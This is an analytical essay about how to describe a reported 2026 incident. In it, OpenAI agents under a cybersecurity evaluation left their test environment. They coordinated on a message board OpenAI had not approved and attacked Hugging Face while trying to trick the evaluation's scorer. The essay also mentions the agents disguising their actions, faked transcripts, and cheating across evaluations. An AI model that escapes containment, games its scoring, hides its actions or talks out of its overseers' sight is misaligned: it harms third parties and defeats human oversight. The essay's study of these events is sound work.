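In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack.

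The investigators themselves wrote about motives. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their finding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an effort to understand the evaluation's scorer, the program that marked the agents' answers. Early public accounts had assumed the agents were looking for the answers. Some tasks were apparently impossible as set, and much of the discussion on the message board was about how to trick the scorer into passing them.

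"Motivated" is a mental term, but here it separates two explanations that predict different behaviour. Agents looking for answers should search for files of solutions and stop once they have them, while agents trying to understand the scorer should search for its code and then test what they have learned. Messages and records of actions can therefore support one explanation over the other. They can't show whether the agents had anything like a human motive, which the word "seemed" leaves open.

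Other descriptions of the same events go further beyond the evidence.

| Wording | Who used it | What logs could support | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coordinated" | Wijk and colleagues | Shared messages followed by joint action | Very little |
| "seemed primarily motivated by" | Wijk and colleagues | A search aimed at the scorer more than at the answers | A purpose, stated cautiously |
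| "colluded to cheat" | SC Magazine UK | Joint work on tricking the scorer | Knowledge that this was against the rules |
| "escape" | Defense One | Agents acting outside the test environment | A wish to be free |
| "sacrificing themselves" | Defense One | Some agents giving up their own runs or results to help others | A self that the agent valued |

The last two phrases come from the opening of a report by Defense One (2026), an American defence publication. "Escape" makes the agents sound like prisoners. If the investigators are right about the motive, the agents were more like students who break into the school office to find out how the teacher marks the exam. They left the test environment to do better on the test, not necessarily because they wanted to get away.

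The report of self-sacrifice also fits badly with the idea that AI systems have learned to value their own survival. Harari had told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", but agents that give themselves up for a group sound more like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, whose individual copies don't mind being shut down.

Defense One also writes that the agents disguised their actions, and a mental term may be hard to avoid here. If an agent changes the record of what it did and has written that someone might otherwise notice, most people would reasonably call that hiding. But transcripts are less reliable than they look. According to noze, 7% of those the investigators examined were faked. The TaskRabbit transcript has a similar but much smaller problem, because one line of GPT-4's "reasoning" came from a researcher. Readers can tell only because the Alignment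 Research Center printed that line in red.

The terms of the investigation also affected who became the main character. Redwood Research explains that its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI later said that agents had been using unapproved message boards since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its credits to run its models. Questions about who set the impossible tasks and who should have noticed the message board were outside the report's scope. A journalist who relies on the report will naturally write a story about agents in which the company's staff hardly appear.

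A retelling could easily lose the investigators' finding, quoted in SC Magazine UK, that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". Unlike Sable, which never wastes a move, these agents were a large and often unreliable crowd. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still told readers that the incident was "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents doing things their programmers hadn't intended. A version that kept the 700 attackers but left out the poor judgement would sound much more like the work of a mastermind, and people might well remember that version.

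### What counts as agency in 2026

In 2023, researchers chose the goal for GPT-4, told it to hire a worker and clicked the buttons for it. In 2025, researchers gave Claude a goal and left blackmail as the most obvious way to pursue it. In July 2026, OpenAI set the evaluation, but over several days the agents found their own route to the scorer through another company's systems.

Three months before the breach, Quanta Magazine concluded that AI systems "show no evidence of having developed their own goals or desires". In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell similarly argues that a language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations". The breach doesn't refute either claim, because the evaluation gave the agents their overall goal, a high score, and trying to understand the scorer is a sensible step towards it.

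But if agency includes goal-directed behaviour, such systems have some, and critics who say they have none are claiming too much. When OpenAI's agents could not complete a task as set, they looked for another route, as the weather company's program did on a far smaller scale when it found a second supplier. The agents turned to the program that marked the task. Nobody told them to take each step, and they used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The behaviour isn't limited to one company's agents. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, and describes the problem as a model pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. That description doesn't require intent, so it meets the standard that Summerfield and colleagues, also at AISI, set for careful language.

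The breach gives some support to each side in the exchange between Hinton and Mitchell. The agents adopted a subgoal nobody had assigned and harmed someone else in pursuing it, which is unlike Mitchell's example of a person fetching coffee. But the reported subgoal was to get information about a scorer, not to survive, so the breach doesn't confirm Hinton's expectation that capable systems come to protect themselves.

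Some researchers set a much higher standard for agency. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, studies how living things maintain themselves. He argues that a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a body, with parts that depend on one another and can fail. A cell must keep working to stay alive, but a chatbot's answers don't affect whether the chatbot continues to exist. Di Paolo thinks a machine that really cared about itself would sometimes turn down work, perhaps by asking if a job could wait until tomorrow.

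By that standard, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no autonomy. The standard is clear and would be a good reason to reject a story in which they longed for freedom, but lacking autonomy in this sense doesn't make them less dangerous. Mitchell herself says that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

These descriptions also affect ideas about regulation. Mitchell argues that people who see AI as a tool will want to regulate it like cars or medical devices, while those who see it as an agent that might go rogue will want more aggressive measures, such as limits on computing power. The breach only partly fits either view. OpenAI failed to contain a product it was testing, a familiar problem for safety regulators. But the product found its own way to the victim, so a regulator who checked only whether it worked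 as designed could easily miss the danger.

A sentence can report both the company's failure and the agents' attack without mentioning desires, as in "OpenAI failed to contain the agents it was testing, and they attacked Hugging Face while trying to find out how their test was scored." Bender and Inie's advice to make people the subject of the sentence would give "OpenAI used its agents to attack Hugging Face", which is false because the company didn't order the attack. "The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face" leaves out the company.
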